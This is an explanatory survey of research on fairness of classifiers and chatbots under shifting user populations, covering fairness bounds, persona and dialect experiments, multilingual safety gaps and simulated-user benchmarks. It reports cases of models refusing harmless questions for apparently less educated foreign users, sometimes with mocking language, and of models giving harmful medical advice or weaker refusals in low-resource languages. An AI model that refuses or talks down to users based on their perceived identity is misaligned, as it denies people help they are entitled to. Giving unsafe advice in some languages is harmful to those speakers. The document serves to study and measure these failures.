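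They also offer a repair for operators who have to maintain demographic parity, perhaps for legal reasons. It estimates the new base rates from unlabeled data and then resets each group's threshold. On the synthetic data, this reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020 but raised the equalized odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15. An operator who retunes a system every time its users change may therefore maintain one fairness measure while worsening another.

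### When groups only grow or shrink

If one group's share of users grows but its members and their requests stay the same, none of the three criteria changes, because each compares rates within groups. The overall rate does change, and *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) shows that the largest possible change equals the demographic parity gap. In the paper's example, a model predicts a positive outcome for 80% of one group and 40% of another, so its overall rate can be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on the groups' sizes.

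They then trained classifiers on census data from California and ran them on 11 other states with different racial compositions. With two standard fairness methods, the rate of positive predictions still fell below its target in states with a larger proportion of White residents. Their own method limits the gap between groups and holds the overall rate near the target. It kept the rate closest to the target in all 11 states, though the rate still varied somewhat because the states differed in more than their racial makeup.

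### Guarantees that allow for some change

An operator who can't assume that base rates will hold still may be able to say how far they could move. Chen and colleagues turn such a limit into a bound on demographic parity. If the base rates of two groups can change by at most *B*ₐ and *B*_b, then

new gap ≤ old gap + *B*ₐ|*T*ₐ − *F*ₐ| + *B*_b|*T*_b − *F*_b|

To calculate the bound, the operator needs only the old gap, each group's true- and false-positive rates, and the limits on how far each group's base rate can move. Suppose both groups have *T* = 0.8, *F* = 0.1 and a base rate of 0.3, and neither base rate can move by more than 20 points. The gap starts at zero and can grow to at most 28 points. It reaches 28 if one group's base rate rises to 0.5 and the other's falls to 0.1, because the classifier then flags 45% of the first group and 17% of the second. If both base rates rise to 0.5,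 the gap stays at zero, but the bound is still 28 points because the formula doesn't account for the direction of the shifts.

Chen and colleagues tested the bound on about 1.6 million records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. For each state, they trained classifiers on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then ran them on the same state's 2018 data and compared men with women. A statistical test suggested that income had shifted more over those years than the variables used to predict it, so the assumption was roughly right. The bound overestimated how much the gap between men and women grew, but it was of the right order of magnitude.

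Moving a classifier from one state to another was harder. Between states, race, hours worked and some other inputs were more likely to have shifted than income. This is closer to *covariate shift*, in which the mix of cases changes but cases that look alike are positive as often as before. The bound for covariate shift is

new gap ≤ old gap + Σ √(β(1 − β) × variance of the weights)

where the sum runs over the groups and β is the share of a group that the classifier flags. The weights are the ones used in reweighting, which show how much more or less common each kind of case has become. This bound was useful for only some of the thresholds that they tried.

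The formula's bound can be loose, as the chatbot from the previous section shows. Suppose two groups start with the launch mix of requests and one of them moves to the later mix, which has more health questions and less coding. The actual gap between their refusal rates is 2.2 points. The formula gives an upper bound of 13 points, while the simpler bound from the previous section, which uses the range of refusal rates across topics, gives 5.7. The formula's bound is so high because it must hold even if the refusals fall on exactly the requests that became more common.

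*Certificates for every population within a distance.* Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, ask how badly a model could do in any population close enough to the one it was trained on. They measure closeness by the Hellinger distance *H*, which is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with nothing in common. If only the shares of the groups change, from *p* to *q*, then

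*H*² = 1 − Σ √(*pq*)

A move from an even split between two groups to an 80–20 split is a distance of about 0.23.

The method divides the data into cells by group and true label, such as women who repaid their loans, and measures the model's average error in each cell. It then finds the highest overall error that any combination of cell sizes within the allowed distance could produce. The problem is convex, meaning that any local maximum is also the overall maximum, so standard software can find it. If the model makes errors on 4% of group A and 10% of group B, whatever the true label, its overall error is 7% when the groups are the same size. The certificate for a distance of 0.23 would be about 8.8%, the error when group B makes up 80% of the population.

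Kang and colleagues compared their certificates with the actual errors in 30,000 randomly generated populations, using six datasets on subjects such as income, health and law school. When only the sizes of the cells changed, the worst errors usually came close to the certificate. When the cases within each cell changed as well, the certificates were looser and required more information, including how much the model's error varied within each cell.

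However, the certificate covers only populations in which every group has the same base rate. Kang and colleagues chose these because a classifier can then satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds. They also show that if base rates are equal and the error is at most ε in every cell, neither gap can exceed ε. The certificate does not cover a population in which only one group's base rate has risen, however slightly, and this is the change that upsets demographic parity. If no population with equal base rates lies within the stated distance of the training data, the method gives no certificate.

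*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents Shifty, a training method designed to guarantee fairness when the shares of different groups in the population change. Shifty fits a model to one part of the training data. It reweights the rest to match the new population and uses it to calculate an upper limit on the model's unfairness there, at a chosen level of confidence such as 95%. If the limit is low enough, Shifty returns the model. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

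The developer has to supply each group's new share or a range for it. If given ranges, Shifty checks the worst combination within them. The guarantee matters mainly when the groups whose shares change are different from the groups being compared. Suppose a model flags 40% of older women and 20% of everyone else. If a tenth of each sex is older, the gap between women and men is 2 percentage points, and if half of each sex is older, it is 10. An auditor who looked only at sex would see the model become less fair but would not know why.

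Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on data about university entrance exams and students' later success. The models it returned avoided unfair bias after the population changed, unlike models from existing methods. However, Shifty sometimes returns no model. That is better than a false assurance of fairness, but it doesn't much help an operator who has to deploy something.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues object in *Input-agnostic Certified Group Fairness via Gaussian Parameter Smoothing* (2022) that developers often don't know the new shares, or even a range for them. Their certificate holds for any input, but they get this by redefining fairness. They call a model fair if its predictions for each group stay close to those of the best model trained on that group alone. A model that is fair in this sense may still flag two groups at very different rates if the best models for those groups do.

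### Applying these results to chat

A chatbot that either answers or refuses counts as a classifier in these proofs. Chatbots pick their words partly at random, but Chen and colleagues allow for random decisions. The assumptions about users are harder to meet.

Equalized odds still holds after base rates change only if a group's harmless requests remain similar to its earlier ones, and a change of topic alone can make them differ. Suppose the chatbot whose users moved from coding to health questions refuses every harmful request. It refused 2.2% of harmless requests at launch and 3.5% a year later, though it was just as likely as before to refuse any given question. If only one group's interests had changed, the groups' refusal rates for harmless requests would now differ by 1.3 points, and equalized odds would no longer hold.

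That is covariate shift, and I would expect it to be common for a general-purpose chatbot, because people can ask it about anything.

Barrainkua and colleagues write that most real shifts combine several simpler ones, and that developers of language systems cannot foresee every context in which people will use them.

True labels are also harder to get for refusals than for loans. A bank eventually learns who repaid, but whether a request was harmful is a matter of judgment, usually left to an AI judge. Suppose the judge evaluates the model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. It recognizes every harmful request but also mislabels 1% of the harmless ones as harmful, regardless of whether the model refused them. If 1% of requests are truly harmful, about half of those labeled harmful are really harmless, and the model appears to refuse only 46% of harmful requests.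 If 3% are truly harmful, it appears to refuse 68%. The real rate is 90% in both cases, so an auditor who compared two groups with these base rates would report a 22-point gap in equalized odds that doesn't exist.

Sometimes the right label depends on who is asking, as with the advice to skip breakfast. If more people who take insulin start using the model, that advice will be harmful more often. Barrainkua and colleagues call a change in the link between inputs and labels *concept shift*. Neither the theorem on equalized odds nor the two bounds from Chen and colleagues cover it.

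Group membership is just as uncertain. Asiaee and Aryan assume that the operator knows each person's group at deployment, but a chatbot's operator often has to guess it from dialect or other clues. With two groups of equal size, if the guess is wrong for 10% of people in each, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 8. If new users' writing is harder to classify and the error rate doubles to 20%, the measured gap falls to 6, and the operator might report an improvement even though the true gap is still 10.

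Users also change their behavior in response to the model. Chen and colleagues study loan applicants who change their applications to get past a classifier, and their bound on the gap grows with how much the applicants can change. Rewording a question takes a chatbot user almost no effort and, as the previous section described, can greatly raise the chance of a harmful answer. If one group learns such wordings sooner than another, the model will refuse a smaller share of that group's harmful requests, and equalized odds will fail even if the topics and base rates stay the same.

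By limiting the error rate for each type of request, a developer can still make a promise that holds when the query mix changes. A group's overall rate of refusals on harmless requests is a weighted average of its rates for the different types. If none of those rates exceeds 3% in either group, the two overall rates can't differ by more than 3 points, whatever each group asks about. The same goes for harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. With 20 types, two groups, and both harmless and harmful requests, there are 80 combinations to test. By the rule of three, if the model makes no errors on 100 prompts for a combination, its error rate there is probably below 3%, so the developer would need about 8,000 prompts. The promise wouldn't cover types of request outside the test, or new wordings that the model handles differently.

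## Experiments that vary who appears to be asking, and in what language

A limit on the error rate for each type of request protects a group only if the model handles that type of request the same way for everyone. Researchers check this by asking the same model the same question while changing who appears to be asking. They put a name, a biography or personal details before the question, or rewrite it in another dialect or language, and compare the replies. A consistent difference must come from the words they changed, though not necessarily from the identity those words were meant to convey.

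### Two experiments from 2024

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short first-person biography of the supposed user. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and SciQ, which contains science exam questions. The main biographies described a neuroscientist from Boston, an astrophysicist from Mumbai with imperfect English, a Texan with little schooling, and a Russian villager with little schooling and imperfect English. As a control, the models also answered every question with no biography.

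On TruthfulQA, all three models scored significantly below the control for less educated users and for non-native speakers. The largest drop in accuracy was for the user who was both. On SciQ the losses were smaller, and GPT-4's were not statistically significant for these users. The refusal rates, averaged over both sets of questions, show a different pattern:

| Apparent user | Claude Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3-8B |
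|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| Educated American | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| Less educated American | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Educated foreigner | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.60% |
| Less educated foreigner | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Claude was the only model that refused some users much more often than others, and it did so only when users were both less educated and foreign. Comparing users by origin alone or by education alone would have understated this effect. The researchers also read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated users. Claude declined to discuss nuclear power, anatomy and women's health with some less educated users from Russia or Iran, but answered the same questions for other users.

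In a further test, the biographies in each pair differed only in education. Claude answered 94.8% of the science questions correctly for an educated Iranian and 69.3% for a less educated one, compared with 94.1% and 91.7% for the two Americans. Refusals count as incorrect here, so the model may have refused some of the questions it missed rather than answering them wrongly.

Comparisons with the control can mislead, because a biography adds particular wording to the prompt as well as an identity. Llama 3 scored 88.7% on the science questions in the control, 77.0% for the educated Iranian, 74.3% for the less educated American, 67.4% for the educated American and 66.0% for the less educated Iranian. The losses did not follow education or nationality in any simple way, so the low score for the less educated Iranian is not, on its own, good evidence of discrimination. Simply adding a biography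 did not cause the losses either, since Llama scored 89% to 91% with biographies adapted from those of real PhD students.

Claude also seems to have misunderstood some of the prompts. In several replies it spoke as the villager, in broken English, and in others it declined because the question had nothing to do with the fishing and old cars in the biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that people don't usually talk to chatbots this way and that their invented biographies were caricatures, which may exaggerate the results. The 10.9% refusal rate is good evidence that a user's apparent identity can change how often a model refuses, but it is a poor estimate of how often Claude would refuse a real Russian villager.

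OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) describes an experiment with a much fainter cue, the user's name, which ChatGPT can remember from earlier conversations. OpenAI compared replies to identical requests under different names. It used GPT-4o to look for differences that reflected harmful stereotypes, so that it could study millions of real requests without staff reading private chats. The full study covered two genders, four races and ethnicities, 66 tasks and six models.

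Accuracy and rates of made-up facts were the same whatever the name suggested about gender or race. GPT-4o's ratings identified harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall. The rate was up to about 1% in some domains for older models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rate. GPT-4o's ratings matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time on gender stereotypes but less often on racial and ethnic ones, so the low rates for race are less trustworthy.

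Open-ended tasks with long replies had the most stereotypes, and "Write a story" had more than any other prompt in the test. If many more users asked for fiction, the overall rate would rise even if ChatGPT stayed the same. OpenAI has made the method part of its standard evaluations, so it could compare models over time, but only if it held the mix of tasks steady.

### Whether newer models still show these effects

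Later experiments suggest that newer models still respond differently depending on who seems to be asking, though none is an exact replication because they use other cues and measures.

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) ran the largest test of imperfect English. They took writing requests that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese and had a language model translate each into English at several levels of skill. They varied the level separately for content, organization, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation. 34 open-weight models answered the same 5,000 translated prompts, and another model rated the replies on a five-point scale.

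Improving one aspect of a prompt by one point on a four-point scale raised the rating of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points, depending on the aspect. Making the model ten times larger raised it by about 0.21. If these effects are linear, going from the worst to the best level on the most important aspect would raise the rating about as much as making the model a hundred times larger. The models mostly did not reproduce mistakes in spelling and grammar, but badly organized prompts with a poor vocabulary tended to get replies with the same weaknesses, which is a problem for people who use a chatbot because they find it hard to write well in English.

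Some of this has little to do with fluency. For the lowest level of content, the researchers told the translating model to make the ideas vague or off-topic, so those prompts may have lacked information that any assistant would need. Mechanics is a cleaner test of fluency, and it and content were the two aspects that mattered most. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of different prompts with similar meanings, mechanics still mattered, but better grammar went with slightly worse replies. The model that rated the replies agreed only moderately with human raters (correlation 0.55).

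Refusals can still depend on a stated identity. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports 706 prompts that a model completed for some stated identities and refused for others. Several were harmless sentence openings about anarchism, where one might expect a consistent policy. The count alone does not prove that identity was the cause, because a model that picks its words partly at random can refuse a borderline prompt on one try and answer it on the next. The researchers therefore also compared refusal rates between identities on these prompts, and attribute the difference to the identities.

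*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) looked for signs of the user's background in replies to programming problems, where it should be irrelevant. Greetings that reflected the background appeared in 65% of the replies. References to nationality appeared in 30% of the models' written reasoning but only 9% of their replies, so someone who read only the replies would underestimate how often nationality came up. These figures do not show that anyone received worse code.

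*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested models including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's legal advice differed between apparently Black and apparently White users, but which group got the more favorable answers depended on the cue used to signal race. So the effects have not disappeared, though they look less like simple prejudice against one group. None of these experiments gave the villager's biography to a newer Claude model, so they don't show whether it would still triple the refusal rate.

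### The same advice for people with different needs

A model can treat all users identically and still serve some of them badly. Kempermann and colleagues, whose main results appear in the first section, tested this by telling only the grader, not the model, who the user was.

The researchers collected 2,700 Reddit posts about health and money and had GPT-4o turn those that asked for advice into questions anyone might ask, whatever their circumstances. Two researchers chose six questions for each of eight themes, such as debt and home ownership. The professionals who invented the client profiles had postgraduate degrees and said they had experience in healthcare or financial advice. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to. The researchers kept the three best profiles for each level of vulnerability in each theme.

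GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing the profiles. OpenAI's o3 model graded the replies, with instructions to consider how likely and severe any harm would be and whether the reply included adequate safeguards.

Graders gave the replies about 5 out of 7 when they had no profile of the user, but gave the same replies only 3 when the profile described a highly vulnerable client. A profile of medium vulnerability lowered the score to about 4 for health advice but made little difference for financial advice. For clients of low vulnerability, the score without a profile was, if anything, slightly too low. Graders who know nothing about the user seem to imagine someone with few problems.

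An average safety score therefore depends on who uses the model, even if every reply stays the same. Suppose the share of highly vulnerable users rises from 10% to 30%, replacing people for whom the advice scores 5. The average then falls by 0.4 points. The operator wouldn't notice the drop unless its graders knew something about the users.

Real users might get better advice by telling the chatbot about themselves, so Kempermann and colleagues tested this in a second study. For each theme, they asked 100 regular users of language models to rank 14 facts about a person, such as income and debts, by how likely they were to mention them. Ten professionals ranked the same facts by how much they mattered for safe advice. The researchers then added one, three or five of the top-ranked facts to each question and collected new replies.

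With more context, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a grader without a profile. It made no significant difference which group's ranking was used, largely because the two groups chose nearly the same facts. For health questions, an average of 4.5 of their top five facts were the same. Users seem to know which facts are relevant, but the full profile held 14, and a model given only five can't take the other nine into account.

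The grader is the weakest part of the study. Experts had not validated it, and it might mark down almost any advice after reading a long list of a client's misfortunes. The researchers are somewhat reassured that the same pattern appeared with three models in two fields, but o3 graded all six combinations, so the pattern could come from how o3 grades. The second study also relied on what people said they would disclose, which may differ from what they type when they are worried about a symptom or a bill.

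### Personas that don't describe the user

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 16 open-weight models refuse harmless tasks when the prompt mentions one of 15 social groups. The prompts asked, for example, whether a Muslim person would classify a text as offensive, so they varied the person being discussed rather than the user, despite the paper's title. The model had to guess a third party's opinion, which is not quite the same as being assigned a role. It might therefore refuse because it avoids speaking for a group, so a refusal doesn't show that members of that group get worse service.

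Refusal rates depended most on the model, followed by the task, the persona and the wording of the prompt. When asked to judge offensiveness, Llama 2-13B refused 87% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B never did. Across all models, the average refusal rate was 15% for judging offensiveness, 6% for politeness, and 1% for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused much less than older ones, but Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma.

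Personas still had an effect in some models. Qwen1.5-32B refused 17% of the offensiveness prompts that mentioned a persona and none of those without one. Averaged over models and tasks, refusals were most common when the persona was Black (14.7%) or White (12.3%) and least common when the persona was able-bodied (4.2%). The high rate for White personas suggests that the models were responding to race as a subject, not only to minorities.

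The answer format seems to have mattered more for some models than the overall ranking suggests. A third of the prompts let the models answer freely, and the rest asked for only a label. Nearly all refusals by Qwen1.5-32B and Gemma2-9B on the offensiveness task came from the free-answer third. The program that counted refusals also included any reply that began with "no" followed by a comma or period. But "No," may well be the start of an answer if the question is whether a Muslim person would classify a text as offensive. The prompts without personas told the model to classify the text and did not invite that reply, so the count could exaggerate the effect of personas. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues did not have people check the counts, but they do conclude that earlier work overestimated persona effects.

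### Refusals in other languages

A real change of users can bring a change of language, for example when a product launches in a new country. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash refuses harmful requests as reliably in four West African languages as in English, with 14 requests in each language. The *refusal centroid drift* in the table is Faruna's name for the share of English refusals lost in another language, calculated as one minus the ratio of the refusal rate in that language to the rate in English.

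| Language | Approximate refusal rate | Published drift | Drift by the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yoruba | 55% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Igbo | 50% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Hausa | 40% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Igala | 35% | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The published drift figures are the English rate minus the other rate, so they understate the loss as Faruna defines it. The refusal rates are more useful, but rough. With 14 requests, a 35% rate means about five refusals, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 65%. The test is too small to support the ranking of the four African languages, which Faruna attributes to how much training text was available in each.

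Two design choices may also have widened the gap with English. The English requests were blunt, while the others were framed culturally, for example as a historical account or a role for the model to play. Faruna chose this framing so that the requests would resemble what a native speaker might naturally write. He argues that language matters more than framing, but gives no refusal rate for framed requests in English. The refusal counter also searched mainly for English phrases, so it could have recorded a polite refusal in Igala as compliance, but it counted very short replies as refusals, which would narrow the gap. The size of the weakness is therefore uncertain, though Faruna shows that it exists by documenting at least one harmful answer in each of the four languages.

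*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) avoids the framing problem by translating the same harmful prompts from English into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. An AI judge scores each response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. For the 12 models the test could measure, the average score was 0.03 lower across all four languages than in English alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53.

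English makes up a quarter of the four-language figure, which makes the drop look smaller. Gemini 2.5 Flash averages about 0.49 in the other three languages, a drop of 0.16 from English, and the average drop for the 12 models is about 0.04. Two DeepSeek models were slightly safer in the other languages than in English. Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese all have plenty of text to train on, so the losses in Igala could still be much larger than these modest ones.

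The remaining two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored a perfect 1.00 in every language, including Japanese, because their providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The results therefore don't show how the models would respond without the filters, or how often the filters block harmless requests in each language, both of which matter to a business moving into a new market.

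### Wrong answers in other languages

Refusal tests don't measure whether a model gives bad advice when it does answer. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, wrote 12 pairs of matching questions in English and Hausa about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. Some described an emergency, and others asked about a traditional remedy or invited the model to approve a dangerous step, such as stopping tuberculosis treatment after two months. Two fluent Hausa speakers independently scored 128 replies against Nigerian treatment guidelines. A correct answer received 2 points, a partial one 1, a wrong or unusable one 0 and a harmful one −1.

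Five small models that can run on an ordinary computer averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. A frontier model accessed through Google's Gemini API scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa, and gave no harmful answers in either language. Two of the small models had extra medical training, which didn't help in Hausa.

Among the small models, one of the medical models timed out on most Hausa questions, and Llama 3.1-8B often answered in Swahili, an unrelated language. Others gave confident but wrong answers, which are worse because a patient might follow them. The two raters disagreed about what counts as harm, mostly over whether garbled text in an emergency qualifies. Between 25% and 38% of the small models' Hausa replies were harmful, depending on how one resolves that disagreement, compared with 5% in English.

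The result for the frontier model rests on very little data. Gabriel and colleagues lost some of the model's replies to service errors, and the published averages imply that they scored only eight, four in each language, all about tuberculosis. On those same questions the small models averaged about 1.6 in English and 0.05 in Hausa, so the gap between them and the frontier model is still wide. But four replies are too few to show that frontier models are safe for medical advice in Hausa. The raters also had no clinical qualifications, though they had written guidelines.

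*KatotohananQA* (2025) compares how truthfully models answer TruthfulQA questions in English and Filipino. The models gave truthful answers to 94.72% of the questions in English and 83.87% in Filipino, so false answers were about three times as common in Filipino. The gap was wider for questions designed to be tricky (12.5 points) than for straightforward ones (8.9 points).

The gap between English and Filipino also varied widely between models, from zero to 27 points. GPT-5 scored 97.72% in Filipino, and no model exceeded 97.85% in English, so its gap was at most 0.13 points. If Filipino speakers grew from none of a chatbot's users to a fifth of them, and everyone asked questions like these, the average model's rate of false answers would rise from 5.3% to 7.5%, while GPT-5's would barely change. However, TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, so models may have seen its questions during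 training, and GPT-5 might do worse on new ones.

The evidence suggests that differences in truthfulness between languages are shrinking for the best models, at least among widely spoken languages. Operators who use small models to save money or work offline can't assume this is true of their models.

### Whether a stated identity works like a real one

Most of these experiments use one cue to stand for a whole group. Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts and three models to test whether the choice of cue matters. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what salary to request, or whether an employer was breaking the law. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. The researchers signaled race with a first name, the use of African American or standard English, an earlier conversation by a real person of that race, or a plain statement of the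 user's race.

For each prompt, they measured how far a cue moved the answer from what the model gave with no cue, then calculated how closely these shifts matched. The shifts were almost identical when the same kind of cue was used for Black and White users, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was only 0.66 when different kinds of cue were used for the same race. The kind of cue therefore mattered more than the race it signaled. Adding any name to the prompt changed the answers, but typically Black and typically White names changed them in nearly the same way.

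This complicates OpenAI's reassuring result. Names hardly separated the groups, while dialect and explicit statements often did, so an audit that uses only names may find little bias because names are a weak cue. OpenAI tested for stereotypes rather than differences in advice, and its result could still be right, but it doesn't cover race or gender in general. OpenAI itself says that information other than names probably matters too.

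Dialect correlated least with the other cues, with an average correlation of 0.49. It also changes the words and grammar of the question, which a model might handle badly without connecting them to any race. The user gets a worse answer either way, but in that case training the model to ignore statements about race would not fix the problem.

Simulated users may also differ from real ones in ways that the cues don't capture. A language model wrote the imperfect English that Zhou and colleagues used, and real learners make other mistakes, which depend on their first language. Real users can also rephrase a question when the first answer is poor, though having to do so is itself a disadvantage. Experiments with real participants can test whether actual speakers of a dialect get worse answers. Many of the experiments above also bypassed the consumer app, and some behaviors, such as sycophancy,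 can differ between the app and the API.

Even a perfectly realistic simulation would not show how many such users there are. Claude's refusal rate was 7.3 percentage points higher for the less educated foreigner than for the control. If people like that send 1% of requests, the overall refusal rate rises by 0.07 points, which nobody would notice, but if they send 30%, it rises by 2.2 points. The three profiles that Kempermann and colleagues used for each level of vulnerability raise the same problem, since they were not a representative sample of any population. The researchers suggest using census data to choose more representative profiles. That would better reflect a country's population, but the people who ask a chatbot about debt or chest pain are not a random sample of that population.

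## Studies in which real people use the model

Testing a model in conversation requires someone to play the user. Paying people to do this thousands of times for each new version is slow and expensive, so evaluators often use a second language model instead. This *simulated user* gets a short brief, such as to return a kettle, and chats with the model being tested.

Studies with real people cost more, but they capture behavior that researchers didn't specify in advance. The written profiles in the previous section changed who seemed to be asking. Real people also decide what to ask, what to leave out and what to do with the answer, and any of these choices can change the result even when the model stays the same.

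### Online shopping in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used real people in place of the simulated user in τ-bench, a popular test of customer-service agents. In its retail tasks, the agent looks up and changes orders in a database while it talks to a customer. A program counts a task as a success only if the database ends up exactly right and the agent has given the customer all the required information. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-4o, so only the customers varied.

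The participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The Americans were either White speakers of Standard American English (SAE) or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and were divided into three age bands. Everyone from the other countries was between 18 and 34. Most groups had about 40 people, and each person did four tasks from a pool of 18.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
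|---|---|---|
| SAE, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| SAE, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

These rates measure task success, not refusal or honesty. The evidence about fairness is the 11.2-point gap between the two American dialect groups, which remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), but only 22 AAVE speakers of that age took part. Differences between countries were not significant, but with about 160 conversations per country, the study would usually have missed a true difference of five points.

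It's unclear why the agent did worse with AAVE speakers. The two groups' messages were nearly the same in length and politeness. The agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of tasks with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2% with the other group. It may have misread the dialect, but the groups also differed in race and perhaps in other ways that the researchers did not measure. The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures and the agent alone for about a quarter, but they did not break this down by dialect.

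Whatever the cause, the gap means that a change in who shops will move the average. If 80% of customers speak SAE and 20% speak AAVE, the agent's success rate is

0.8 × 50.6 + 0.2 × 39.4 = 48.4%

If the two groups become equal in size, the average falls to 45.0%, even though the agent and the gap between the groups stay the same. The study's own American average, 45.2%, is close to this because the researchers recruited the two groups in similar numbers, so it is not an estimate for American shoppers in general.

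The program that scores the tasks adds some uncertainty to all these rates. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked people who had done τ-bench tasks whether the agent had succeeded (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*). People counted 71% of the tasks the program had marked as failures as successes, and 33% of those it had marked as successes as failures or only partial successes. If the program scores one group's conversations more strictly than another's, the measured fairness gap is also wrong.

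### How well simulated shoppers predict real ones

Seshadri and colleagues also ran the tasks with GPT-4o as the customer. They ran each task five times and sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty, from no successes to five. At each level, they took the difference between the agent's success rate with people and its rate with simulated users. The *calibration error* is the average size of these differences, weighted by *w*, the share of human attempts at each level:

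calibration error = Σ *w* × |success with people − success with simulated users|

For the Americans as a whole, the calibration error was 15.1 points. At the hardest level, the agent never succeeded in simulation but succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with people. At the level where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. These errors can cancel out in an overall average. The simulated success rate was 50.0%, almost identical to the 50.6% for SAE speakers, even though their calibration error was 11.7 points.

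The measure probably exaggerates the problem. An agent that succeeds at a task 15% of the time has a 44% chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks at the "0%" level were easier than they looked. Even a second round of simulation would have produced some successes on those tasks. Chance also adds to the error because the formula ignores the direction of each difference. For a group of 40 people, a perfect simulator would still show an error of about four or five points. The differences between India, Kenya and Nigeria could easily be noise, but the difference between the dialect groups is larger and is based on more people.

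Simulation was less accurate for some groups partly because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated customer, which had no particular dialect, age or country. A group whose success rates were far from that customer's would have a large error, and AAVE speakers had the lowest success rates. The simulated customer was also polite in 39% of its messages, compared with 20% for real people, and asked questions about twice as often as they did.

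Seshadri and colleagues tried two changes to the simulated customer, and neither reduced the calibration error for every group. Telling the customer to be less polite reduced the error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indians, but raised it by 2.4 for SAE speakers. Giving the customer an Indian name and home city reduced the error for Indians by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenyans raised theirs by 8.6. Some of these differences are probably due to chance.

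Changing the simulator can affect an agent's success rate more than a fairly large change in real users. On all 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. The difference of almost 9 points is more than twice the drop in the dialect calculation. Sonnet 4.5 may be a more capable customer, or it may have seen the tasks during training. A developer who upgrades the simulator and the agent together could mistake the effect of one upgrade for that of the other.

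Tests with simulated users can also overstate how well newer agents do with real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people and 31 simulators do 165 retail and airline tasks with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users tended to give all the relevant details at once and to stay cooperative when the agent made mistakes. More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically.

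A simulator can also be accurate for one kind of customer and inaccurate for another. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares a Claude-based simulator with real customers in 374 sales conversations. The simulator overstated how close eventual buyers were to a purchase by about a tenth of a stage in the buying process, but its error was four times as large for people who never bought. Its simulated non-buyers showed about half as much resistance as the real ones. If more people start visiting a shop just to browse, a simulator that worked well for last year's customers will become less accurate.

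Simulated users may still be good enough for choosing between models. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites an earlier study, SimulatorArena, in which simulated users and people ranked AI assistants similarly on math tutoring and document writing. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. But an operator who has promised to keep a fairness gap under two points needs accurate rates for each group as well as a correct ranking, and the shopping studies suggest that simulators can't reliably provide those rates.

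### Medical advice for the public

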